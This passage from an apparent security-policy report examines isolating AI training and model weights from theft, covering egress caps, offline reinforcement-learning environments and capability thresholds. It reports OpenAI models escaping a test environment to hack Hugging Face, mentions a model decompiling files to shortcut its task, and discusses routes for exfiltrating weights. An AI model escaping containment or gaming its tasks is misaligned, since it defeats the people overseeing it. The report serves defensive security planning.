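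The trial leaves out physical security, so it probably understates the burden of full isolation. Searches at the door, a ban on phones and constant escorts for visitors would slow people down even if every program ran at normal speed. A small trial may also miss delays that appear only when thousands of employees need approvals from the same few reviewers.

Anthropic has not published a productivity figure from the trial or the analysis of costs and timelines. It has not said whether it still doubts that isolated networks are feasible. It plans to run inference systems in isolated environments "in the near future", which suggests it now considers isolation practical for at least some uses. Anthropic has not said which models or users the plan covers, or whether copies of the same models will stay on public servers.

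### OpenAI's offline systems

OpenAI tightened its internal security in 2025, according to a *Financial Times* report that July. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) notes that the report relied on several unnamed people close to the company. Dataconomy reported that OpenAI had moved proprietary technology onto offline computers and required explicit approval for every external network connection. It had also installed fingerprint scanners in parts of its offices and increased physical security at its data centers.

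OpenAI also divided its staff into compartments, a practice it called "information tenting". For example, it restricted development of o1, a reasoning model, to designated team members, according to *OpenAI thinks it's being watched* (Gülen, 2025). *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* (McKay) reports that the rules also limited which employees could discuss projects in shared spaces. Compartments mainly protect research methods, but they also reduce the number of employees whose accounts a thief could use to reach a new model.

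None of these accounts explains what "proprietary technology" includes. The offline computers cannot hold the only copies of the models behind ChatGPT, because those models must run on servers that answer requests from the internet. The offline computers might hold source code, research results, old checkpoints or unreleased models. OpenAI has something like a weight vault only if they hold model weights, not just code and documents.

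OpenAI reportedly sped up the changes after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a competing model in January 2025. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Offline storage does not prevent distillation, because anyone with an account can collect answers. So OpenAI was presumably also worried about spies or dishonest employees taking its technology directly.

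OpenAI's rule on outgoing connections may predate the 2025 policy described in press reports. In a June 2024 post on the security of its research infrastructure, OpenAI wrote that its research environment could send traffic only to approved internet destinations. The 2025 policy may have extended this rule to more of the company. Neither the post nor the press reports mention a cap on how much data can go to an approved destination, so an intruder who controlled one might be able to send out the 1 TB model at full speed.

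In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They used a previously unknown software flaw, among other methods, according to Brandsit's *OpenAI tightens its AI testing rules following the Hugging Face incident*. OpenAI then announced stricter isolation, tighter restrictions on networks and tools, and monitoring for risky behavior. It also paused some aspects of training for two weeks, according to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

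These changes were a response to models escaping, not to weight theft. But a network meant to stop a thief from sending weights out has to withstand the same techniques the models used. The escape showed that a capable attacker inside a software-enforced boundary can find a flaw that the boundary's designers missed. It is not publicly known whether the approval rule from 2025 applied to the test environment, or whether OpenAI still uses the offline computers.

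### What the measures have cost

The two companies have disclosed several costs, but none is a price for isolation alone:

| Period | Measure | Disclosed cost | What else the cost covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic's ASL-3 security | 5.2 percent of employees in security and related jobs | All other security work |
| April to early summer 2026 | Anthropic's company-wide security effort | About 150 product engineers reassigned, most new features paused | Reliability and privacy |
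| Summer 2026 | Anthropic's response to the test incidents | Higher-risk reinforcement learning paused for several weeks | Detecting escape attempts |
| Summer 2026 | OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face incident | Some training paused for two weeks | Containing and monitoring models |
| By October 2026 | Anthropic's isolated research environment | No figure published | |
| November 2026 to January 2027 | Anthropic's preparation for its next model | Pretraining delayed by at least six weeks | Alignment work |

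If all 150 engineers worked on the security effort for two to three months, they did 25 to 38 person-years of work. Even at $1 million per engineer per year, that work would cost less than $40 million. Pausing features may have cost more, and Anthropic also moved an unspecified number of researchers from model training to safeguards and security.

The six-week delay is probably the most expensive measure. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced it in an essay on November 30, 2026. In the passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), he gives better security for the weights and better alignment as the main reasons. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes a delayed release, but Amodei refers to pretraining in his essay. The delay could last longer if Anthropic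 is not satisfied with its progress by January. Amodei considers six weeks very substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public on November 19, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). It can pay for more engineers and specially built rooms, but it can't use money to recover time lost to competitors, so money is not its main constraint.

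These figures also cover temporary efforts, while isolation would slow work every day. Anthropic has said little about lasting effects. In 2025, it wrote that stricter reviews of code changes had not significantly reduced its engineers' speed, partly because Claude helped with routine reviews, but it gave no measurements. It has not said how often the bandwidth limit or the default block interrupts legitimate work.

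Developers have good reason to keep the rate of a bandwidth limit secret, since a thief who knew it could stay just below the level that sets off an alarm. Disclosing how much output researchers lose in an isolated environment, whether 5 or 30 percent, would hardly help anyone steal weights, but it would help other developers decide whether to build one.

The six-week delay gives a rough idea of how much lost time Anthropic might accept. A permanent 12 percent slowdown would set Anthropic back about six weeks a year, so if isolation slowed research by less than that, the yearly loss would be smaller than the delay it has already chosen. A 30 percent slowdown would set it back almost 16 weeks a year, more than the lead that one American developer usually has over the next.

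## Isolating final training when reinforcement learning is large

A developer that cannot accept a permanent slowdown in all its research might pretrain the 1 TB model on a connected cluster, then move it to a small isolated cluster for post-training. The isolation would then disrupt only a few weeks of work by a small team.

This plan depends on post-training needing little GPU time. Suppose pretraining uses 10,000 GPUs for 60 days. If post-training needs 2 percent as much GPU time, 400 isolated GPUs can finish it in a month. If it needs as much as pretraining, the developer has to isolate 20,000 GPUs, along with everything they connect to, to finish in the same month.

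### The growing share of post-training

Post-training used to take a very small share of the computing. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that OpenAI described in 2022, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning took less than 2 percent of the total. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 for about $5.6 million, according to the review *LLMs4All* (2025), and used about 0.2 percent of the GPU-hours for post-training. In January 2025 it released R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. DeepSeek had made R1 from V3's base model, mainly with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek later put the cost of that extra training at $294,000, or about 5 percent of the two models' combined cost.

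*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) measured each stage of training for Olmo 3, an open family of models. Training the 32-billion-parameter base model took 1.12 million GPU-hours. Turning it into an ordinary chat model took another 7,128 GPU-hours, while turning it into a reasoning model took 96,561, or 8 percent of the reasoning model's total.

The largest companies were already using much more computing for reinforcement learning. xAI used ten times as much for Grok 4 as for Grok 3, according to Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*. Quantum Zeitgeist's *xAI Launches Grok 4 to Enhance Reasoning and Multimodal Understanding* says this work ran "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 GPUs. xAI did not publish how much computing went to each stage of training. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246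 million GPU-hours and cost $490 million in total. If half of those hours went to reinforcement learning, an isolated cluster of 10,000 GPUs would have needed almost a year and a half to complete that stage.

Epoch AI assumes that GPUs reach 5 to 20 percent of their peak speed in reinforcement learning and 15 to 35 percent in pretraining. At those rates, reinforcement learning might do only about half as many calculations as pretraining in the same GPU time. But a developer has to isolate the GPUs regardless of how efficiently they run.

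The highest published shares come from Cursor, which makes a programming tool and builds its Composer models on Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.5. A Cursor vice president said that about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 went into the Kimi base and the rest into Cursor's own training (Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*). Cursor's share rose to 85 percent for Composer 2.5 (The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*). Both figures include further pretraining on code, so reinforcement learning alone accounts for less. A company that starts from another company's base model will also have a higher share than one that trains its own.

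Moonshot has not published how training is divided between stages for its Kimi models, but its post-training has become more elaborate. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes pretraining on 15.5 trillion tokens, followed by one joint stage of reinforcement learning. For K3, a year later, Moonshot used reinforcement learning to train nine complete models, one for each combination of three kinds of task and three levels of effort, and then trained a single model to imitate all nine, according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. Scale AI, which sells training data to large developers, now works mostly on reinforcement learning, according to Kantrowitz's *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (2026).

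Final training runs are also only part of the work. For Olmo 3, Morrison and colleagues found that experiments and failed runs made up 91 to 93 percent of the computing for reinforcement learning. With those included, reinforcement learning took 17 percent of all the computing for the Olmo 3 family. A developer can run many experiments on smaller models outside the isolated cluster, but any that need the protected model have to run inside, and the cluster must be large enough for them.

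### One step of reinforcement learning

*Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the process in unusual detail. The training machines select a batch of tasks, such as bugs to fix in a real program, and send them to rollout machines that hold full copies of the weights. There the model makes several attempts at each task. It writes reasoning and then a tool call, for example a command to run the program's tests. The call goes to an environment, a temporary virtual computer with the program and the necessary tools. The environment returns the output, and the model continues. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, one attempt can include hundreds of tool calls and run to hundreds of thousands of tokens.

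When an attempt ends, software scores the result. The training machines then compare each score *r*ᵢ with the average for all *n* attempts at the same task:

*A*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − (*r*₁ + … + *r*ₙ)/*n*

If two of eight attempts succeed and earn one point each, the average is 0.25. The successful attempts get an *A* of 0.75 and the failed ones get −0.25. In its simplest form, the update to the weights *w* is:

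*w* ← *w* + η Σ *A*ᵢ ∇log *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave the tokens it wrote in attempt *i*, ∇ measures how a small change in each weight would affect that probability, and η sets the size of the step. The update makes successful attempts more likely and failed ones less likely. The training machines then send the new weights to every rollout machine. Cursor does this without waiting for all attempts to finish, and a rollout machine may switch to new weights partway through an attempt.

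Most of the hardware generates rollouts. For the larger Olmo 3 reasoning model, generation used 87 percent of post-training energy, and the GPUs that adjusted the weights were idle about three quarters of the time, waiting for rollouts. In security terms, this stage is therefore more like serving the model to the public than like pretraining, because many machines hold complete copies of the model and answer a constant stream of requests.

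Some developers use the same machines for training and for serving customers. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes one inference system that serves customers, runs evaluations and generates rollouts. A developer that isolated its final training stage would have to split such a system in two, and could no longer move GPUs to training at night and back to serving customers in the morning.

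### Sending new weights after every step

Rollout machines need each new version of the weights quickly, because attempts by an outdated model are less useful for training. For the largest models, sending the weights can take most of a step, according to *Miles v0.1* (2026). The table gives transfer times for Kimi K2, a one-trillion-parameter model, from four sources: LMSYS's *Updating 1T parameters in seconds* (2026), a comparison of methods; *checkpoint-engine 0.4.0* (2026), documentation for Moonshot's own tool; vLLM (2026), from the developers of a widely used inference program; and *fabric-lib* (2025), which describes a direct transfer method.

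| How the new weights travel | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Through shared disk storage | Several minutes | LMSYS |
| Broadcast from a few training GPUs | About 50 seconds | LMSYS |
| Moonshot's tool, to thousands of GPUs | About 20 seconds | *checkpoint-engine 0.4.0* |
| In pieces sent in parallel, at two bytes per parameter | 7.5 seconds | vLLM |
| Directly from 256 training GPUs to 128 inference GPUs | 1.3 seconds | *fabric-lib* |

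Sending 1 TB in 1.3 seconds requires about 770 GB per second, while RAND's example cap for SL4 would allow 50 GB a year. Any outgoing limit strict enough to protect the weights would block these updates, so the training and rollout machines have to be inside the same boundary.

Rollout machines also send a lot of data back to the training machines. When the model is a mixture of experts, Cursor's rollout machines send a list of the experts used for every token, so that the training machines can use the same ones. K3 uses 16 experts in each of 92 layers. At two bytes per expert, the list would take up about 3 kilobytes per token, roughly 1,500 times the size of the token itself.

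Inside the boundary, preparing and loading new weights may take longer than sending them over the network. *FlashNext-RL* (2026) describes a system that sends 260 GB to six groups of inference GPUs after every step. The data could cross the network to each receiving machine in 0.7 seconds, but the whole update takes 15 to 18 seconds because the machines also have to gather, convert and load the weights. The SL5 draft requires encrypted links between the chips in an enclave. If encryption slowed the links somewhat, steps in a system like this one would hardly take longer.

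Developers have also learned to send much less data. One training step changes most weights too little to register at two-byte precision, so the training machines can send only the changes. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports that this losslessly reduces the data by up to about a hundredfold, which would shrink a 1 TB update to 10 GB. Cursor compressed its updates for a one-trillion-parameter model to a few gigabytes and uploaded them to shared cloud storage. An outside company, Fireworks AI, downloaded them to the rollout machines it ran in the United States and Europe.

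*INTELLECT-2* (2025) spread its rollout machines even more widely, sending them new weights over the internet as it trained a 32-billion-parameter model. At two bytes per parameter, a full copy of the weights is 64 GB and takes almost nine minutes to send over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection. The transfers did not hold up the run because training and generation continued in the meantime.

Distributed systems like these make it easier to find enough GPUs, but they put a full copy of the model at every site. Someone who has already stolen one full copy can also keep it current by stealing the later updates, which are only a few gigabytes each.

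### What needs outside access

The environments are harder to isolate than the weights because much of what the model has to learn involves the outside world. Composer 2 could search the web during training. *Glasseek* (2026) trained a small open model mainly to answer questions by searching. Programming tasks often need software packages from public collections. Some tasks come from outside suppliers, who may run the environments on their own servers, and a developer may pay to use another company's model to grade the answers. Live feedback, such as whether customers keep the code the model suggests, comes from the public product.

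The number of environments is also very large. Moonshot created 51 million environments from 1.5 million different starting images to train and evaluate K3, according to codepointer's reading of the company's report. *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, describes a system that keeps tens of thousands running at once. A single Cursor cluster can manage hundreds of thousands.

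All these environments run programs that nobody has reviewed, because the model has just written them. Moonshot gave each agent a separate virtual machine after finding that aggressive agents crashed ordinary containers, which share one operating-system kernel. While training Composer 2.5, Cursor found the model decompiling Java files to reconstruct code it was supposed to write itself. Programs written by the model during training cannot run in a weight enclave, which allows only signed code, so Thiergart and colleagues place them on the wider isolated network.

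Cursor's environments can reach the internet only through a proxy, a relay that checks each request against detailed rules and removes sensitive information. The proxy is meant to keep the model from affecting outside systems. It would also hinder a thief, who could not simply connect to a server abroad. But a proxy that allows searches will also let through stolen data hidden in the wording of a search, so the developer still needs a cap on total outgoing data.

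### Weights inside, environments outside

A developer could therefore keep the training and rollout machines inside the boundary and put the environments outside it. If 100,000 attempts run at once and each produces 50 tokens a second, together they produce 10 MB a second at two bytes per token, or about 860 GB a day. Generating these tokens takes 2,500 GPUs if each GPU produces 2,000 tokens a second, as Cankaya and colleagues assumed in their worst case.

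If all of that text crossed the boundary, a thief who controlled the rollout machines could send out the full 1 TB in 28 hours. But only the tool calls have to reach the environment, and the model's reasoning can stay inside, where the training machines use it. If tool calls are a tenth of the tokens, about 86 GB a day has to leave. Web pages, test results and scores are incoming data, so they don't count toward the outgoing cap.

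The table shows the minimum time a theft would take if the developer sets the cap to match the traffic. The third row assumes that tool calls compress as well as the chatbot answers Rinberg and colleagues tested. The last row assumes that the environments are offline and that only 1 percent of tool calls go to the live internet, uncompressed.

| What leaves the boundary | Data per day | Minimum time for 1 TB | Minimum time for a 200 GB compressed copy |
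|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 860 GB | 28 hours | 6 hours |
| Tool calls only | 86 GB | 12 days | 2 days |
| Tool calls, compressed to a tenth | 8.6 GB | 4 months | 3 weeks |
| Only tool calls to the live internet | 0.86 GB | 3 years | 8 months |

Keeping the reasoning inside helps, but not nearly enough on its own. The tool calls alone come to almost 800 times the 110 MB a day at which stealing a 200 GB copy would take five years. In a larger run, with 100,000 GPUs generating rollouts at the same speed, tool calls would total about 3.5 TB a day, enough to carry out the full file in seven hours. The one-tenth proportion is also uncertain, because a model that edits a file may have to write out the whole new version as a tool call.

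Reinforcement learning makes it easier to use the check for hidden data that Rinberg's team proposed, which recomputes some of a model's answers. The developer already runs every attempt through the model again to work out the update. If it also recorded the random seeds, it could check all the tool calls with little extra computing. If the check worked as well here as on chatbot answers, it would limit hidden data to about 0.5 percent of the traffic, or 430 MB a day. Sending out a 200 GB copy of the weights would then take more than a year.

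But the tool calls would leave before the training machines checked them, so the developer would detect a fast theft only after some of the data had gone. The check is also harder when rollout machines switch weights partway through an attempt, because the developer has to know which version of the weights produced each token. And the check is useless if the thief also controls the training machines.

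### Offline copies of the outside world

The developer can go further by disconnecting the environments from the internet and any other outside network, while keeping a fast link to the rollout machines. Stolen data that reached an environment would then still be inside the building. Staff would bring in copies of software packages, websites and other material in advance.

For programming, this mostly takes storage and upkeep. Cursor creates some of its tasks by having an agent delete a feature from a real program, which the model then has to rebuild. The program's existing tests score the result. Once the developer has brought in the program and the packages it uses, the task needs nothing more from outside. If each image took up 1 GB, a collection as large as Moonshot's 1.5 million images would total 1.5 petabytes. A one-way link of 10 gigabits per second could bring that in within two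 weeks.

Websites are harder to reproduce. A stored copy always returns the same page, so developers can repeat an experiment exactly, and a model that misbehaves cannot damage a real site. But the copy goes out of date and lacks any page nobody saved. A model trained on it gets no practice with recent news, broken links or sites that block automated visitors. Tasks such as booking a trip or managing a cloud account need a working imitation of the service, which someone has to build and keep similar to the original.

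User feedback can arrive in daily batches through a one-way link, since a day's delay matters little for most kinds of training. Outside graders are harder to accommodate because they need to see the model's answers. The developer can replace them with its own model inside the boundary, but this requires more GPUs and may make the grading worse.

Offline copies do not protect the training run from sabotage, because a malicious package or web page is just as harmful after staff have copied it in. However, the attack would have to work without outside instructions and could not send anything back.

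### Daily updates on physical media

An isolated cluster large enough for this work may not fit in one building. The SL5 draft forbids network connections between enclaves, so two sites would have to exchange updates on drives, perhaps once a day. Thiergart and colleagues do not work out the details of such training.

In one version, both sites would start the day with the same weights, train separately and record the total change to each weight. Couriers would exchange encrypted drives overnight, and both sites would apply the average of the two changes. For the 1 TB model, the changes would take up 2 TB at two bytes per weight. At the speed Mazzie measured, copying them to a drive would take about six minutes, so most of the delay would come from the journey and the approvals.

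Whether the model would still learn well is less certain. *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3* (Feng and Bertoncini, 2026) reports completing 50 steps on K3 within a day. At that pace, with daily exchanges, the sites' models would diverge for 50 steps between exchanges. Google DeepMind researchers showed in 2023 that small models can tolerate about 500 separate steps in pretraining. Reinforcement learning may tolerate fewer, because each site's model also generates its own training material. A site with only rollout machines would be worse off, because its attempts would come from weights up to a day old. Cursor updates the weights even during an attempt to avoid much shorter delays.

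Moonshot's method for K3 could be adapted to require fewer deliveries, though Moonshot did not choose it for security. The nine specialized models could train for weeks in separate enclaves, and staff would then carry them to the enclave where the final model learns from all nine. For the 1 TB model, the nine would take up 9 TB, which fits on a single large drive. The last enclave would need enough GPUs to run the specialized models alongside the final one.

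Fewer deliveries also mean fewer chances to steal a drive. A drive with one day's changes is worth little by itself. But a thief who already had the base model and could decrypt every drive that one of the sites sent or received could reconstruct the finished model.

### What a thief gains from the base model

If the developer isolates only post-training, thieves can still steal the base model from the connected cluster. How much they gain depends on whether they can finish training it themselves. Evidence from open models suggests that adding some reasoning ability is cheap. At about $2 per GPU-hour, the final post-training of the larger Olmo 3 reasoning model would cost roughly $190,000. DeepSeek's figure for R1 is similar, at $294,000, although R1's base model had 671 billion parameters.

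For narrower skills, the cost can be even lower. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) describes a research agent whose training cost about $1,700 in total, compared with more than $30,000 for an earlier agent with similar results. *Glasseek* took 1,776 GPU-hours, or about $3,600 at the same price. The inference software group LMSYS (2026) trained K3 for 12 hours and raised its score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 43 to 77 percent. But Moonshot had already trained K3 to reason, so this run may have drawn partly on existing abilities.

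These costs exclude the trials needed to develop each recipe. A thief could use published recipes, but a frontier developer's own recipe might be much better. The thief could also buy answers from the developer's public model and train the stolen base model to imitate them. In 2025, DeepSeek used such imitation to turn several open models from other companies into reasoning models. It trained them on 800,000 examples it had prepared using R1, without any further reinforcement learning.

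Cursor built Composer 2 by further training Kimi K2.5, another developer's model. It used about three times as much computing as the base model had taken and built a large system of training environments. On Cursor's own programming benchmark, Kimi K2.5 scored 36 percent, Composer 2 scored 61 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 64 percent. On Terminal-Bench, a public test, Kimi scored 47 percent and Composer 2 scored 62 percent. A rival developer or a state with its own AI program could do the same, but a criminal group would find it very hard to.

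A good base model can also stay useful for a long time. The research firm SemiAnalysis says that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base, GPT-4o, and that post-training alone drove the company's progress for 18 months. If so, a rival who stole that base in 2024 would have had the starting point for OpenAI's flagship models for the next 18 months.

A thief can legally download an open model, so stealing a base model is worth the risk only if it is better than the open ones. In the summer of 2026, the open model K3 scored 57.1 on an index of general ability, compared with 59.9 for the leading model, Claude Fable 5, according to codepointer. When the gap is small, there is little reason to steal an unfinished model, and most of what is worth protecting comes from the last stage of training.

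A stolen base also makes the isolated cluster easier to rob, because the thief needs only the difference between the base and the finished model. LMSYS trained K3 with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and stores everything new in small additional matrices. If these matrices had 1 percent as many parameters as the 1 TB model, they would take up 20 GB at two bytes per parameter. Under RAND's example cap of 50 GB a year, a thief could extract them in less than five months, while the full model would take 20 years. Ordinary training changes many more of the weights, so the difference would usually be larger. In either case, a developer that leaves the base on a less secure cluster should base the cap on the size of the difference rather than the full model.

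### When isolating the last stage is worthwhile

The value of isolating the last stage of training depends on how much better the finished model is than the best model a thief could make without access to that stage. This difference was small when post-training mainly taught models to follow instructions. It is larger now that post-training adds much of a model's skill at programming and long tasks, and it is largest for thieves who lack the computing power, environments and expertise to do similar training.

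Isolation has become harder for the same reason. The developer has to isolate far more GPUs, keep copies of the packages and websites that the tasks use, and move many of its experiments into the weight enclave. Its engineers would also lose some convenient ways of working. For example, Cursor's engineers could change the training code during a run without restarting it. In a weight enclave, each change would have to wait for review and a signature.

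When reinforcement learning is a large part of training, leaving pretraining connected saves relatively less. Pretraining is also the easier stage to isolate, and isolating it would help protect the base model from theft. A developer with a long reinforcement-learning stage would do better to keep the weights behind one boundary from the start of pretraining to the end of post-training, with the reinforcement-learning environments outside it. If the developer can adopt only one more measure, taking those environments offline would add the most protection against theft over the network.

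The original plan still suits short, specialized training. codepointer reports that Moonshot could run a reinforcement-learning experiment on K3, with texts of up to a million tokens, on a few hundred GPUs. A developer could isolate a cluster of that size and use it to teach a model one sensitive skill, such as finding software vulnerabilities, through tasks that need no internet access. The finished version would also have to stay on protected machines.

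## Isolating only the most capable models

A developer can also keep only its most capable models on isolated machines. This disrupts less of the company's work, but the developer has to know early enough which models need protection and keep every copy of them off other machines.

### How developers set thresholds

Thiergart and colleagues let each developer set the threshold for which models are covered. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic already have written capability thresholds, but tie them to looser security requirements.

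Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) centers on "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds protections. Version 3.1, published on April 17, raised the security standard for misuse risks to "Security Level 2+". According to the summary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, this means RAND's SL2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers who do not work for a state. RAND does not require physically separate machines until SL4.

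OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI does not release a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For a Critical model, it also requires safeguards during development, even if it does not plan to release the model. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, noted that High capabilities trigger security controls but OpenAI had not yet specified its response to Critical ones.

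Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It recommends security roughly at SL4 for models that could help expert teams make weapons far deadlier than COVID-19, and for models that could greatly speed up research in fields such as AI. But Anthropic does not commit to meeting SL4 on its own. For the weapons threshold, it promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3, which does not cover state programs that target the company. For the research threshold, it promises ambitious security projects and much more complete logging. Anthropic reasons that if careful developers stopped to build defenses while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace.

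A model meets the research threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In version 3.1 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) clarified that this means doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve, which is harder than doubling researchers' productivity. Version 3.2, from April 29, mainly strengthened outside review. In an amended securities filing in November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. Version 3.0 does not require the company to isolate a model when the threshold is met.

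### The timing problem

A developer has to choose a cluster before training starts, but it can test a model's capabilities only once the model exists. OpenAI ran into this problem in August 2026 with Astra, a model it had not yet released. After a few days of tests, the company concluded that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, announced stronger protection and encryption for weights, isolated test environments, and a pause in any internal work with Astra that did not meet the new requirements.

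OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that eleven days later, some Astra training and evaluation met the new standard, but a significant number of workloads remained paused until engineers could move and upgrade them. OpenAI prioritized safety and alignment work, and described the cost and the delays to its research as great. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first Critical model.

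Many of these measures were also a response to the Hugging Face break-in, not to the risk of theft. OpenAI has not said whether it moved Astra's weights to different machines or what happened to earlier copies. But the episode shows that a late move can take a long time, even when a company treats it as urgent.

Moving the model late also cannot undo earlier exposure. By the time testing ends, dozens of the 1 TB model's checkpoints may be in ordinary storage, with more copies on evaluation machines. The developer can delete them all, but an intruder already in the old cluster may have taken one.

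One solution would be to predict capabilities before training. In its first policy, from 2023, Anthropic aimed for a safety margin in its tests that would cover a sixfold increase in training scale. In October 2024, it admitted that it could not make such predictions with confidence using its methods and had relied on rough estimates. Testing finished models has become harder too. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the company's threshold for automated AI research, but said that ruling this out increasingly depended on subjective judgment.

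Another solution is an earlier warning level. Google DeepMind's version 3.1 added "tracked capability levels", which trigger an assessment and proportionate protections when a risk becomes significant but before it becomes critical. Google DeepMind (2025) also says it applies some security measures before a model reaches a critical level, as part of normal development. Warnings help only if the developer uses the time to prepare stricter protections. OpenAI effectively had a warning when it rated an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High in cybersecurity, but it still had to pause work on Astra because the stricter environments were not ready.

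The developer could instead put any promising model on the isolated cluster from the start, and release it to the ordinary network if it turns out to be less capable than feared. This makes sense if:

*S* < *p*(*D* + *E*)

Here *S* is the number of days the developer loses by isolating the whole run, *p* is the chance that the model will pass the threshold, and *D* is the number of days lost to a late move. *E* is the harm from having left copies on the ordinary cluster, measured as the delay the developer would accept to avoid it.

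Suppose, using made-up numbers, that isolation makes a 90-day run 11 days longer and moving the run into isolation late takes 21 days. If the developer ignores the exposed copies, it should isolate the run from the start only if the chance of passing the threshold is above 52 percent. If it would accept a 30-day delay to avoid exposing them, the cutoff falls to 22 percent.

The timing problem is therefore worst for the first model to pass a threshold. Once Astra had passed, OpenAI could expect a larger successor to pass too, and could plan for that from the first day of training. In less obvious cases, the developer could decide at a fixed point before reinforcement learning whether to isolate the model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues, and the developer could use the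 same review to decide where the run takes place.

Some models will pass a threshold only after release. OpenAI describes what Astra can do with "the right tools and access", and better tools can make the same weights more capable. A developer therefore has to retest older models too, and by then the weights may be in data centers around the world.

### Checkpoints, siblings and smaller models

Capability usually grows gradually, so a model just below the threshold may be almost as capable as one just above it. Suppose the 1 TB model trains on 10,000 GPUs and passes the threshold in its last week. The checkpoint from a week earlier is below the threshold, but a thief could finish the training with about 1.7 million GPU-hours, which would cost $3.4 million at $2 per GPU-hour. That is more than the $1 million budget of RAND's OC3 attackers but well within the $10 million budget of an OC4 operation.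 A developer worried about state agencies should therefore isolate that checkpoint as well, and probably several earlier ones.

Sibling models share most of their training but may refuse different requests. A developer might have one version for the public, another for vetted customers and a third for its own researchers. The public version may do badly on a test of dangerous skills because it refuses to answer, but a thief could remove the refusals with a little fine-tuning. The developer should therefore test the version that refuses least and apply the result to all the versions.

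Smaller models are harder to classify. Developers often train a small model on a large one's answers because the small one is cheaper to run. The small model may learn much of what made the large one dangerous, and its smaller file is easier to steal. Thiergart and colleagues list a protected model's outputs among the assets to secure, because a thief could use them to imitate the model.

An egress limit does little to stop a thief from training an imitation on a model's answers. DeepSeek needed only 800,000 examples to turn other companies' open models into reasoning models. If each example had 5,000 tokens, the full set would take up 8 GB at two bytes per token. Under a cap of 110 MB a day, stealing a 200 GB copy of the 1 TB model would take five years, but stealing 8 GB would take 73 days, or about a week after tenfold compression. The imitation would probably be worse than the original,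 and the thief would also need the computing power to train it. Still, if a developer isolates a strong model but lets staff train small models on its answers outside, the developer is itself moving some of the capability out.

A cautious rule would treat every model as covered if it shares weights with a covered model or learned from many of that model's answers, until tests show that it is below the threshold. But developers use their best models to prepare training material for many others, so after a year the rule might cover nearly everything a developer trains, and isolating only the most capable models would save very little.

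OpenAI uses several criteria rather than a single score. Its strictest safeguards apply to all cybersecurity work and to any work involving Astra or its specialized cybersecurity models. A separate monitoring rule covers reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for any model at least as capable as Sol. Together, these rules should cover some sibling and smaller models that a test of the main model would miss, although OpenAI has not said how it classifies a model trained on Astra's answers.

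### An OpenAI model at Los Alamos

A powerful model can be useful in isolation if its users already work inside the isolated facility. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons in New Mexico. OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) describes Venado as a resource Los Alamos shares with the two other American nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. OpenAI said it would review proposed uses selectively and have its researchers with security clearances advise on safety.

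In May 2025, an OpenAI representative arrived at the laboratory with armed guards and locked metal briefcases holding drives with the weights of o3, then the company's latest reasoning model. This account comes from Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* by Joshua Keating, who visited the laboratory. The announcements by OpenAI and the laboratory do not explain how the weights got there. Greenblatt preferred the same method for moving weights between data centers, though its safety depends on the guards and the encryption. Neither OpenAI nor the laboratory has said how the drives were encrypted.

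Venado first ran o3 for a broad range of science, then moved to a classified network, in August according to Vox. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced on August 28 that o3 was running there for national security research, including studies of how plutonium ages and how to protect against biological threats. Scientists use o3 from their desktop computers, as they would a chatbot. Venado's 2,560 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips have enough memory for about 200 copies of the 1 TB model, so an isolated installation can serve many people.

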